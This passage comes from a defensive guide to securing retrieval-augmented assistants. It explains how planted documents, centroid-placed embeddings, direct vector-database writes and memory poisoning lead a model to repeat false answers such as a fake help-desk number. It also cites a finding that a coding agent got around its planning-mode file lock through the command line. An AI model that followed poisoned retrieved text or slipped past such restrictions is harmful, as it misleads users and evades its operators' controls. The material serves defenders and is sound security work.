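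Thornton's results also varied by corpus. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 trials, with or without keyword search, but he records 0% overall success because the search also returned the documents for nearly every harmless question about security. That would matter to an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed, but the documents still reached the model. In a security vendor's collection of 156,777 documents, texts written for another corpus failed in all three trials, while texts written with that collection's embedding model ranked first or second in all three.

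To compare models, Thornton put the planted documents directly into each model's input alongside five honest ones. GPT-5.3 repeated usable attack instructions in 7 of 15 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9 and Llama 4 in 14. With so few cases, the gap between the first two means little. The documents gave advice such as how to bypass a login check, so the test partly measures whether a model refuses to give dangerous instructions. A planted document containing a false telephone number would not trigger such a refusal.

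### One document per question

When only one of the top five texts is planted, the model usually also receives legitimate chunks that contradict it. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), deals with this by describing the true answer as outdated. Two attacks from autumn 2026, *ToxicRAG* and one by Zhao and colleagues, extend the idea with text that gives the accepted answer and then describes a later correction that supposedly replaced it.

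For example, Zhao and colleagues asked a model how many episodes the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had. The answer is 23. In the text they planted, they gave that figure but wrote that a later production record had confirmed 24, and the model answered 24. A legitimate company document may contain the same kind of correction, since policies and telephone numbers change, so telling the model to ignore updates would make many of its answers wrong.

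With Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 82% of questions from both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and on 40% from MS MARCO. Across four models, the rates ranged from 24% to 82%. CorruptRAG did better on MS MARCO, with 60%, so the longer story isn't always more effective. In a test on Natural Questions, removing the acknowledgement of the true answer reduced success from 82% to 60%, and a bare false statement succeeded 55% of the time.

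In the experiments, the attacker first asked the target system six questions to learn which sources and dates it relies on, but this step may be unnecessary. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with the questions and 73% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. On MS MARCO, the questions did not help.

*ToxicRAG* reports success rates between 61% and 91% across three datasets and four models. In its results for Natural Questions, the one-text version of PoisonedRAG got its planted text ranked first for 90% of questions but succeeded on only 30–46%. *ToxicRAG* got its text ranked first for 47% of questions and succeeded on 86–91%. Once the false text is among the five retrieved chunks, its wording may matter more than its exact position.

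*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, in which two planted documents each supply one part of an argument and the model draws the false conclusion from both.

### Many questions at once

These attacks need a separate text for each question. In a black-hole attack, the attacker instead places entries near the centre of the stored embeddings, so that they rank highly for many questions. Suppose an index holds three legitimate chunks with embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an attacker plants a chunk with embedding (1, 1, 1). If a question's embedding matches that of any legitimate chunk, the planted chunk ranks second by cosine similarity, ahead of the other two.

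| Question | Best honest score | Second-best honest score | Planted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

When the system retrieves two chunks (k = 2), the planted chunk is one of them for every question whose embedding has no negative numbers, except an embedding of all zeros. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, many of them negative, so this result isn't guaranteed, but a chunk near the centre of a real collection can still be close to an unusually large number of questions. An attacker who can submit only text has to find wording that produces a suitable embedding, while one who can edit vectors can choose the position directly.

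A planted document can be retrieved for many questions and still fail the generation condition. Zou and colleagues tested an earlier attack that uses strings of random characters to match questions indiscriminately. On Natural Questions, 99% of the retrieved chunks were planted, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time because the strings contained no answer to copy. Such strings could still do harm by pushing out legitimate chunks and leaving the assistant without the information it needs. The attack success rate doesn't count this harm.

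To control many answers, planted text has to contain something that works whatever the user asks, such as an instruction to recommend a certain website. The EchoLeak email used a less technical method to be retrieved for many questions, which was to cover several common office subjects. A text written for one question is retrieved for far fewer. Zhao and colleagues' planted documents did not appear in the results for any of 100 unrelated questions.

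### Why the results disagree

On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 97% of the time with GPT-4 in its original study, 34% with Llama 3.1 8B in Zhao and colleagues' study, and 13% with GPT-4o in Nie and colleagues' fuller system. The studies differed in setup as well as in model. The original attack filled the model's input with five false texts. Zhao and colleagues allowed only one, which competed with legitimate passages. Nie and colleagues split the documents into chunks and used a reranker to choose among them.

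The 13% is weak evidence that a system with a reranker is safe, because PoisonedRAG was not designed to get past one. In the same study, an adapted attack exceeded 90% on the same questions. A company that tests its assistant only with published attacks could greatly overestimate its safety for the same reason.

An attack's success also depends on how users word their questions. Hu and colleagues found that rephrasing the question reduced the success of the older attacks by a further 40–50%, compared with 7% for their own attack. Zou and colleagues found a much smaller drop for theirs, from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions. They planted five texts for each question, compared with one in Hu and colleagues' tests, so some were likely to match the new wording.

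Researchers also count success differently. In Nie and colleagues' simple system, GPT-4o's responses under the PoisonedRAG attack contained the true answer for about 33% of Natural Questions and matched the attacker's answer for 88%. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 21% of the responses must have contained both. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response endorsed the false answer, so a response that merely mentioned it did not count.

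Small differences in success rate may also be due to chance. Most of these studies use 100 questions per dataset. If an attack succeeds on 82 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 73% to 88%. *ToxicRAG* ran each main test once and may have used different questions for different attacks, so its advantage of a few points over the next-best attack is uncertain.

Zhao and colleagues' range of 24–82% is probably the best available guide for a single false ticket in the help-desk index, because they searched full-size collections and included genuine passages that contradicted the planted one. The range applies to an attacker who knows the question and can get the ticket indexed. They tested public trivia and web searches, using open models of up to 70 billion parameters and no reranker. A company's own documents and a newer model could give quite different results.

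### Attacks outside the laboratory

The experiments in this section used private copies of public data. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks such as EchoLeak, AgentFlayer and GeminiJack on commercial products. These show that planted content could get through the products' defences at the time, but they are not evidence that criminals used the same methods.

People plant text outside research settings too, as the CVs with hidden instructions and the Pravda network's articles show. Neither example required a break-in or proves that a crime took place. It is unclear from the CVs whether any employer's system followed the instructions.

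Some planting may be defensive. Hu and colleagues suggest that their method could help website owners mislead RAG systems that use scraped copies of their pages without permission. A company that indexed such a page in good faith would get false answers even though nobody meant to attack it.

The Drift theft was a confirmed crime, but the thieves did not need to plant a document. None of these cases is a confirmed example of a criminal profiting from false text in a company's own index. Such an attack would be hard to recognise, so it may already have happened. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the system answered only 70–83% of the questions correctly before any attack, so a victim who noticed a wrong answer would have little reason to suspect a planted document.

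To prove an attack, the company would need to know which chunks the model had read for that answer, trace the false one to its author, and show that the author meant to deceive. Many companies may not keep those records, and the author may have deleted the original document. A company that did find an attack might not publish it. Reports from security firms usually describe flaws that the firms found themselves and that the vendor has since fixed. The public record therefore shows reasonably well which attacks are possible, but it cannot show how often they happen.

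If an employee whose laptop was stolen called the false number in a planted ticket and gave her password to whoever answered, the company would probably record a telephone scam. Unless somebody asked where she got the number, the ticket could stay in the index, and the retrieval system could show the same number to the next employee.

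## Write access: who may add, change or delete index entries

The false ticket about stolen laptops entered the index through an ordinary source. This is called an indirect write: somebody changes a source, and the ingestion pipeline copies the change into the index. The pipeline makes direct writes by sending chunks to the interface of the database that holds the index. Anyone else who can reach that interface and has enough permission can do the same.

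Writing directly to the index gives an attacker more control than going through the pipeline, because the text skips the parser and every filter. Many vector databases, which store and search embeddings, also let the caller supply the embedding and don't check that it matches the text. An attacker can store a false phone number with the exact embedding of a question about stolen laptops. The entry's cosine similarity to the question is 1.00, even if the two have no words in common. The attacker can also write the metadata and name the HR wiki as the source.

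Direct access often includes permission to delete. In the earlier example, three legitimate chunks about stolen laptops outscored the attacker's five tickets, so only two of the tickets reached the top five. If the attacker deletes those three chunks, all five tickets do. Deleting the only page on a subject does harm even without false text, because the assistant can no longer answer questions about that subject.

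### From a search library to a database with a login

The search library FAISS runs inside another program and handles only numbers, so it has no record of who owns each document. The host program supplies the embeddings, gets back the IDs of the closest ones and looks up the matching documents. A saved FAISS index is an ordinary file, so anyone who can overwrite it can replace the index.

A vector database usually runs as a separate service that other programs reach over a network. When authentication is on, it accepts requests only from callers with a valid password or token. Many products add authorisation, which limits what each caller may do, so that one account can only search while another can also add and delete entries.

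Both checks apply to the program that sends the request. When the pipeline stores tickets from 40 employees, the database receives 40 requests from one account. An employee's name appears in the index only if the pipeline puts it in the metadata, and the database cannot verify it.

### Exposed databases

Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, does not require a login unless its operator turns that on. In April 2025, UpGuard (2025), a security firm that looks for data leaks, found 1,170 Chroma databases that anyone on the internet could reach. It asked each one for its contents, and 406 (35%) returned data. The others either required a login or were empty, so more than 406 may have had no login requirement.

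Most of the 406 seemed to be experiments with little unusual data. Some appeared to supply data to working chatbots, including several with details of rental properties in India. Another held customer support conversations and seemed to belong to a service that helps online shops rank higher in search results. The largest held 4,315 collections, Chroma's name for separate sets of documents.

UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) describes one serious leak, from a database belonging to My Jedai, a small Russian chatbot company. The database held survey answers and 571 different email addresses from people in a programme run by the design company Canva. My Jedai secured it within a day of UpGuard's warning.

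These are all cases of exposure, and UpGuard does not report that anyone altered a database. It demonstrated how an attacker could add misleading documents, remove correct ones and substitute others that send users to the attacker's site. A survey like UpGuard's would probably miss a real attack of this kind, because an outsider has no earlier copy of the text to compare with the current one. Elasticsearch, an older search database, also used to come without a login, and according to UpGuard its makers changed this because leaks were so frequent.

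### The 2026 flaws in Chroma

In 2026, turning on the login was not enough to protect a Chroma database server from the flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-45829. A Chroma collection's settings can name an embedding model for the server to download from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and include code with it. The server loaded the model and ran its code before checking who had sent the request, so it rejected the request only after the attacker's code had run. Someone who can run code on the database server can probably read and rewrite everything in the index, whatever permissions the company has set.

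NVD's *CVE-2026-45829 Detail* lists versions 1.0.0 and later of Chroma's Python edition as affected. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) cites data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, suggesting that more than 73% of publicly reachable Chroma servers ran vulnerable versions in May. The figure doesn't show how many of them were attacked.

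HiddenLayer, the security firm that found this flaw, published five more advisories in June. Several concern tenants, the separate customers or departments that share one Chroma server. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) explains that when a request contains a collection's unique identifier, the server finds the collection without checking which tenant owns it. Any logged-in user who has the identifier can then read, change or delete another tenant's entries. HiddenLayer found the same mistake in Chroma's newer edition, which is written in Rust.

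The built-in permission system has a similar fault. It checks whether a user has permission to write but not which tenant the permission covers, according to HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026). An older version of Chroma's interface also leaves the tenant out of its permission checks, and HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) notes that operators cannot switch that version off. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) shows that a user with permission to update a collection can run code on the server, by the same route through the embedding model.

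| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45829 | Network access to the server | Run code on it | Python, 1.0.0 and later |
| CVE-2026-45833 | Permission to update a collection | Run code on the server | Python, 0.4.17 and later |
| CVE-2026-45830 | A login and the collection's identifier | Read, change or delete another tenant's entries | Python, 0.4.17 and later |
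| CVE-2026-8828 | The same | The same | Rust, 1.0.0 and later |
| CVE-2026-45831 | A role meant for one tenant | Use that role on every tenant | 0.5.0 and later |
| CVE-2026-45832 | A login and the old interface | Get around limits set for each tenant | Python, 0.5.0 and later |

None of the six flaws had a confirmed fix when HiddenLayer published its June advisories. The firm first reported the flaw in collection updates to Chroma in February and says it had received no response when it disclosed the first flaw publicly on 18 May. Chroma released version 1.5.9 around then, but Hadrian, another security firm, found that it still contained the faulty code behind CVE-2026-45829. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry last updated on 28 October, lists versions up to 1.5.9 as affected and gives no fixed version. Such entries can be out of date, so operators should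 also check Chroma's release notes.

None of these sources reports an attack on a real database. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026) lists exploitation of that flaw as "none", but the assessment dates from the day HiddenLayer published the flaw, so it is weak evidence about the months since.

ThaiCERT advises operators to keep the Python server off the public internet and to consider moving to the Rust edition. The Rust edition avoids CVE-2026-45829 but has its own version of the tenant flaw. An employee or an intruder already inside the network could still send the request, although ThaiCERT describes servers on internal networks as unaffected. A firewall should therefore admit only the programs that need the database. If two departments must not alter each other's entries, they should have separate Chroma servers until a fix is available.

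### A write policy for the help-desk assistant

The help-desk company can limit direct writes by giving each program its own account. The ingestion program for each source gets an account that can add and delete entries but not change the database's settings. The answering service, which runs the searches and passes the results to the model, gets an account that can only read. The three index administrators have accounts that can change settings and permissions, and they don't use these accounts for routine work.

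The company should then try each forbidden action to see whether it fails. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that one coding agent's planning mode blocked its file editor, but the agent could still change files through the command line.

Removing the answering service's write permission also limits the damage from faults in other software. SecureLayer7 (2026), a security company, found one in Spring AI, a toolkit for connecting applications to language models and databases. The toolkit inserted a user's search filter into a database command without neutralising its special characters. In applications that passed a user's filter to the delete function, a logged-in user could erase the entire store. Spring AI's developers fixed this in March 2026, in versions 1.0.4 and 1.1.3. Even before the fix, the database would have refused the deletion if the application had connected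 through a read-only account.

Each source should also have its own namespace, a part of the index with separate write permissions. Someone who steals the ticket program's password could then fill the ticket namespace with false entries but could not replace the HR pages. Namespaces also let the company limit how many retrieved chunks come from each source. If at most two of the five chunks may come from tickets and mail, five false tickets that outscore every genuine chunk still fill only two places. The single-document attacks showed, though, that one false chunk may be enough to corrupt the answer.

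#### Staging and approval

New text should wait in a staging area that searches do not cover while software checks it for hidden text, injected instructions and unusually large changes. If a run would delete more than 5% of the HR pages, for example, the ingestion program should stop until somebody confirms the deletion. Otherwise a broken connector, or an intruder in the wiki, could empty the namespace in 15 minutes.

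Automatic checks catch careless attackers better than careful ones. Mohanty and colleagues combined a screen at ingestion with two later checks and reduced the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. They then simulated an attacker who knew about the screen. When they removed the copied question from the start of each planted text and added a plausible title, all 500 test documents passed the screen. Even with the later checks, the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence.

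For sources open to outsiders, a person should therefore approve the text. If the support mailbox receives 120 messages a day and each takes a minute to check, this takes two hours a day. It would take less time to index only the solutions that support agents write after closing a case, instead of the messages. At 15 solutions a day, a second agent could check them in about 15 minutes. But the assistant would lose some recent information, such as a customer's report of a fault that nobody has solved yet.

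#### Rate limits and the log

A limit on how many entries each author can add makes large attacks slower. Suppose the index accepts at most ten tickets a day from each employee. An attacker planting five texts for each of 100 questions needs 500 tickets, which takes 50 days. With one text per question, it takes ten days, and an attacker targeting a single question never reaches the limit. The limit does little to slow attacks by email, because a stranger can keep opening new accounts.

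Every write should leave a record in an append-only log, where nobody can change or erase old records. Each record gives the account, the time, the action and a hash of the text before and after. The log has to be on a system that the index administrators do not control, or a dishonest administrator could alter an index entry and then remove the evidence.

| Rule | Attacker it stops | What still gets through |
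|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for ingestion, search and administration | A thief with the search password who wants to add or delete entries | Anything done with a stolen ingestion password |
| One namespace per source | A thief with the ticket program's password who wants to replace HR pages | A false ticket that ranks highly |
| No write permission for the answering service | A user or planted instruction that tries to make the service erase entries | A planted text that changes the answer |
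| Staging area | Someone who uses obvious injections or makes sudden mass changes | A plausible false statement |
| Approval for sources open to outsiders | A stranger whose email gives a false phone number | A false statement that the reviewer believes |
| Rate limit per author | An employee who opens hundreds of false tickets | One false ticket |
| Append-only log | An administrator who relies on hiding a change afterwards | The change itself, until somebody reads the log |

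### The authorised author who lies

The HR employee who changes five days of leave to fifteen breaks none of these rules. She uses her own account on a page she may edit, and the connector copies it into the correct namespace. A single edit does not reach any limit, and the log accurately records the new text. The rules control who can write and where, but they don't require anyone to check the text against the actual leave policy.

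The company could require a second HR employee to approve changes to the most important pages. An employee who wanted to add false information would then have to deceive or recruit a colleague. If 30 of 600 pages contain leave allowances, bank details or emergency numbers, waiting for approval would delay changes to 5% of the wiki. But the second person may approve a small change without checking it, particularly if most requests are harmless. The log would at least show which account made the edit, although somebody might have stolen the account.

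### When the assistant writes

Some assistants also save text for later use, such as notes about a user, summaries of closed tickets, or past answers. If a later search can return this text, the assistant is a writer too, and its saved text is a sixth source for the help-desk index. Anyone whose text the assistant reads can influence what it saves, including strangers who email the support mailbox.

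*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, expresses this process in two formulas. The first gives the state of the memory after session t:

M(t) = U(M(t − 1), τ(t))

Here τ(t) is everything that happened in the session, including the documents the assistant read, and U is whatever procedure the assistant uses to update its memory. The second gives the notes that the assistant retrieves for a new request x(t):

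c(t) = ρ(M(t − 1), x(t))

Suppose that in session 3 the assistant reads a document containing a false statement. The statement becomes part of τ(3), so the update can carry it into memory, M(3). In session 4, the memory search, ρ, may retrieve the statement from M(3). If the assistant repeats it in its answer, it becomes part of τ(4), and the next update can save it again without any further action by the attacker.

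The attack works only if the assistant saves the false statement, retrieves it later and acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the assistant may shorten or reword the text when saving it, and that the attack requires only the meaning to be preserved. A search for the attacker's exact words could therefore miss the saved statement.

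Researchers at New Mexico State University tested an attack of this kind, called GhostWriter. According to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*, the agents saved the malicious content about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning.

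Outside the laboratory, some companies have tried to influence what assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) found links that open an assistant with a prefilled message meant to make it remember a company and recommend it later. Microsoft says the effect varies between assistants and has changed as protections have improved. These attempts are closer to advertising than to theft, but a criminal could use the same method.

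### Attacks that wait

Testing an assistant just after it reads a malicious document can miss an attack on its memory. In research made public in 2026, Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory. Their account, republished by Stuff, lists four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

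Slow-drift attacks, which build up through small changes, and backdoor attacks, which wait for a particular cue, were the hardest to notice. They could pass tests that examined one step at a time and show their effects only in later interactions. In some sequences, the agent's behaviour looked more suspicious, then less so, before the attack took effect. The researchers recommend testing an agent over a whole series of interactions. They give no success rates for the 2,614 attacks they simulated.

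### How outside text comes back as the assistant's own

Suppose a stranger emails the support mailbox to say that the number for reporting stolen laptops has changed. The write policy keeps the email out of the index. But a support agent asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant reads the mail live through a connector and saves its summary.

| Step | Where the false number is | Label on the text |
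|---|---|---|
| The stranger sends the email | Support mailbox | Outside sender |
| The assistant summarises the mail | Its reply to the support agent | None |
| The assistant saves the summary | Retrieval index | Author: assistant; source: internal |
| An employee asks which number to call | The retrieved summary | Author: assistant; source: internal |

The label is technically correct, because the assistant did write the summary, but a system that trusts internal text more than outside mail will now trust the stranger's number. Approval at the mailbox doesn't help, because the text entered the index through the summary. If the company later deletes the email, the summary stays, and a reviewer will see an ordinary note in the assistant's usual style.

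A saved text should therefore keep the lowest trust level of anything the assistant read while writing it:

trust(saved text) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n))

If HR pages have level 3, employees' tickets level 2 and outside email level 1, a summary based on all three gets level 1, the lowest of the three. The rule has to count everything in the model's input, not only the passages it cites, because an instruction in an uncited email may have shaped the text.

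This rule can quickly make most saved text untrusted. Suppose an assistant reads five chunks for each answer and one chunk in ten comes from outside mail. If the chunks are independent, the chance that at least one comes from outside is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. About two answers in five would get the lowest level, including many that the outside text did not affect. Answering from internal sources alone whenever possible would reduce the problem.

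### Rules for the assistant's own entries

The answering service doesn't need write access to the main index to save notes. It can send each proposed note to a separate program, which adds the trust level and stores the note in a namespace for assistant-written text. Personal notes should be available only to the user they concern, so that a false memory planted through one employee's mail cannot reach other employees. Notes meant for everyone, such as reusable answers, should go through the same approval as text from outsiders.

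*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the study that introduced GhostWriter, tests a defence that combines a policy on what an agent may save with a screen on what it retrieves. It reports that the defence greatly reduced the attack's success while the agents remained useful. Adding the screen makes sense because an assistant may have saved false notes before the company adopted the policy.

Giving saved answers an expiry date also limits the damage. If the assistant deletes them after 30 days and writes new ones from the current sources, a false number will disappear unless a source still contains it. The assistant should go back to the original documents each time, because a new answer written from the old one would keep the mistake.

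The company should log the assistant's memory reads as well as its writes. Some agents retrieve memories through a tool call, which leaves a record, but in others the surrounding software inserts memories into the model's input automatically. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) explains that monitoring only tool calls misses these automatic reads. Such a monitor could record that the assistant gave an employee the false number without recording that the number came from a saved summary.

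## Read permissions: keeping the index from showing what the source would hide

Write permissions don't control who can retrieve text from the index. The shared drive controls access to each of its files with an access control list (ACL), which names the users and groups who may read or change the file. The drive checks this list whenever somebody opens the file.

The connector opens the file with its own account and copies the text into the index. Employees then read the copy through the assistant, so the drive never checks their permissions. Unless the pipeline also copies the file's access control list (ACL) and the answering service enforces it, anyone who asks about pay may get an answer from the salary file.

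Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing requirement as a formula. For a question q from a user u, the system may use only the documents in

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the whole collection, θ is the lowest acceptable relevance score, and P is the permission rule. An ordinary search applies the relevance condition but ignores the permission condition.

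### What a shared index leaks without a check

Arceo and Narsing work for the software company Red Hat and tested their own framework, OGX. They created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal), gave each 100 synthetic documents, and put everything in shared storage. They then asked 300 questions, each as a user from one tenant seeking another tenant's documents. Without a permission check, 98–100% of these questions returned at least one forbidden chunk. Every question asked for forbidden material, so the test doesn't measure how often ordinary questions would leak it.

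In another test without a check, 52% of queries leaked. The test used generated vectors instead of embeddings of real documents, and entries from different tenants had a similarity of about 0.95. Documents from unrelated tenants, such as a bakery and a hospital, would probably be much less similar, but those from two departments of one company might come closer to the test.

With the check on, neither the 300 questions nor 90 attempted prompt injections retrieved any forbidden text. An injection can't make the model reveal a document it never received. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, compared with three to seven seconds for the model to write an answer. The guarantee depends on every document having the correct owner in its metadata. The check also has to run on the server, because someone could modify an application on their own computer to skip it.

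### Copying the permissions

Suppose a salary file is in the HR folder on a shared drive. The HR group can read everything in the folder, so the file inherits that permission. The file's owner has also given access to the finance directors and denied it to contractors. To reproduce these permissions, the pipeline has to store the two allowed groups and the denied group as metadata on every chunk from the file.

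When somebody asks a question, the answering service looks up the person's groups and applies a rule:

show the chunk if (user's groups ∩ allowed groups ≠ ∅) and (user's groups ∩ denied groups = ∅)

The person must belong to at least one allowed group and to no denied group. The table shows what happens if the pipeline copies only the allowed groups.

| Person | Groups | Drive | Index with both lists | Index with allowed groups only |
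|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR officer | HR | Shows the file | Shows it | Shows it |
| Finance director | Finance directors | Shows the file | Shows it | Shows it |
| Contractor on the recruitment team | Recruitment, HR, contractors | Refuses | Refuses | Shows it |
| Sales assistant | Sales | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The contractor is in HR only because the recruitment team is part of the HR group, so the answering service has to expand his groups to find his HR membership. If the service misses a group that grants access, the person can't find a document and will probably complain, but someone who sees a forbidden document because the service missed a group that denies access may say nothing.

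Products also differ in how they resolve conflicts between permissions. In Windows, a permission granted directly on a file overrides a denial inherited from its folder, so the rule above would block some people who can open the file on the drive. The connector has to reproduce the source's rule for resolving conflicts as well as its permission lists.

Storing group names instead of individual names with each chunk makes staff changes easier to handle. If HR has 6,000 restricted chunks and a new officer joins, an index that lists individuals needs 6,000 updates, while one that lists groups needs none because the answering service looks up the officer's group when she asks a question.

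Inherited permissions are easy to miss during an update. When an administrator removes a group from a folder, the permissions on every file inside change, but the files don't. An incremental crawl that looks only for edited files will leave the old permissions in the index. Some chunks may also arrive with no permissions at all, perhaps because a connector failed halfway. The answering service should hide those chunks from everyone until somebody fixes them.

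### Filtering after the search

In post-filtering, the system searches the whole index, then removes chunks the user isn't allowed to read before passing the rest to the model. *RAG Authorization*, part of the documentation for the permission-checking service OpenFGA, calls this the most common approach and says it works well when the search returns a manageable number of candidates.

Filtering results after the search works badly for people who can read very little of the index, because forbidden chunks fill most of the results. Suppose an employee may read 1% of the chunks, and permission is unrelated to relevance. Filtering a top-5 search then leaves 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 permitted chunks on average. To leave five on average, the system has to fetch 5 / 0.01 = 500 candidates, and it will still often end up with fewer.

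| Candidates fetched | Permitted chunks expected | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 5% | Almost none |
| 25 | 0.25 | 22% | Almost none |
| 500 | 5 | 99% | 56% |
| 900 | 9 | Over 99% | 95% |

If a user is allowed to read 80% of the index, a top-5 search leaves four permitted chunks on average, and fetching a few extra candidates usually makes up the shortfall.

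In practice, permission and relevance are often related. A support agent mostly asks about tickets she is allowed to read, so she needs fewer candidates than the table shows. An ordinary employee who asks how the company sets salaries may need more, because restricted HR files rank above the pay page that everyone can read.

Arceo and Narsing tested post-filtering with five times as many candidates as the final answer needed. They measured recall, or what share of the chunks that belonged in the results appeared there. Recall fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks in the index to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Each figure is exactly 100 divided by the number of chunks. Real documents would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so the size of the drop probably reflects the synthetic test more than what a typical company would see.

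Post-filtering did much better in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tested the stored memories of AI agents. With no permission check, 82% of 100,000 model inputs contained forbidden items. Post-filtering removed them all and found as many permitted items as a search that applied permissions before ranking. But each test included only eight distracting items, and the filter could look through 20 candidates, so it never ran out of candidates.

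Even a correct post-filter can reveal something about the documents it removes. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes attackers who measure how long a database takes to process a query or study the results that remain after filtering. For example, if a system always fetches five chunks and shows how many remain after filtering, a user who sees two results can infer that three forbidden chunks also ranked highly. Keyword scores can leak information too. If BM25 calculates a word's rarity from the whole index, a forbidden document can change the score of a permitted one.

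#### The 86.1% figure

*Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 defence papers by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives a much larger number. Citing a 2026 paper by Rohith Namboothiri, it reports that searching first and filtering afterwards exposes unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. The survey's appendix describes this figure as the share of queries that retrieved unauthorised chunks. It lists leaks in the answers separately, at 41.3% and 29.5%.

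Any post-filter retrieves forbidden chunks before removing them, so even a filter that works perfectly could produce the 86.1% figure. The survey also reports the figure second-hand. The figure shouldn't be used to estimate how often post-filtering shows people forbidden text.

### Filtering during the search

Pre-filtering applies the permissions before the system picks the top-k chunks, so forbidden chunks don't take up places in the results. If k is five, an employee who is allowed to read 1% of the index gets the best five chunks from that 1%. Namboothiri calls the general principle authorization-first retrieval.

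OpenFGA describes an approach where the system first fetches a list of the documents the user can read and passes it to the search. This is practical for someone who can read 200 documents, but a list of 200,000 would be slow to fetch and pass on. The system can instead compare the user's groups with the permissions stored on each chunk. Arceo and Narsing report that recall stayed at 1.000 for every index size on databases that could apply this kind of filter during the search, and they recommend these databases for production.

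Large indexes make this harder. Many use HNSW, an approximate method that links each chunk to others with similar embeddings and follows the links towards the question. If most of the linked chunks are forbidden, the search wastes time on them or misses permitted chunks further away. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate the extra work for a search that filters its results with an inflation factor, rounded up to a whole number:

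λ = chunks in the index / chunks in the index that the user may read

For the employee with access to 1%, λ is 100. An HNSW search for five chunks normally keeps 25 to 50 candidates, so hers would have to keep 2,500 to 5,000. Some newer methods add links to the index so that a search can reach permitted chunks without examining as many others.

The check must also cover anything the system fetches later. Some systems follow links from a retrieved chunk to related documents, and Xu and colleagues describe a defence that checks permission again at each link. Neighbouring chunks need the same check when a system adds them to give the model more context.

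#### When a programmer forgets the filter

If one part of an application omits the permission filter, it can leak data. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) simulated such mistakes using 50,000 documents from 20 tenants. When the application filtered the results, two of 1,000 queries leaked another tenant's data. None did when the database filtered the rows before returning them.

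The 0.2% depends on how often the simulated mistakes occurred, so it doesn't measure how often real programmers make them. Budigi and Sirigiri also simulated the separate vector database inside PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, instead of testing a commercial product. But even a small rate would matter in a busy system, because if employees asked 10,000 questions a day, 0.2% would mean 20 leaks.

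In Budigi and Sirigiri's example, the filter on tenant and permitted users is part of the query. A programmer could leave those lines out, although Budigi and Sirigiri say nobody can forget the filter in their design. PostgreSQL's row-level security is safer because an administrator sets the condition once and the database adds it to every query from the application's account. The application still has to identify the employee to the database, and its account must not own the table, since owners are exempt from the condition by default.

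### Separate indexes for separate groups

A company can also give each group its own index that contains only what the group may read. The search then needs no filter, but any chunk that several groups share must be stored in each of their indexes.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chunks. Everyone may read 60,000 of them, and each of eight departments has 5,000 of its own. A complete index for each department would hold 65,000 chunks, for a total of 520,000, or 5.2 times the original collection. One common index and eight small ones would hold only 100,000, but each question would then need two searches. When people share individual files across departments, each new combination of readers needs another index or a filter.

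Han and colleagues look for a compromise between storage and speed. They group chunks that have exactly the same readers, then copy some groups into several indexes and merge others. In their small example with three roles, a complete index for every role takes 1.5 times as much space as a single shared index. Selective copying takes 1.2 times as much and still avoids some of the searching through forbidden chunks.

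In Han and colleagues' tests, the main version of this method answered queries 2.24 to 5.60 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier system that also builds several indexes, and 8.69 to 42.61 times as fast as another, HoneyBee. Each query came from a user with one role, and all roles were equally common, which is simpler than how roles work at most companies. They also found that a single index with post-filtering takes less computation for users who may read most of the collection.

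Separate indexes are most useful for customers who share almost no documents, and they make it less likely that one forgotten filter will expose everyone's data. Customers with very sensitive data may need their own servers because of flaws like those in Chroma. These customers can still share a language model, provided the system gives it only documents the current user may read.

### Asking the source before answering

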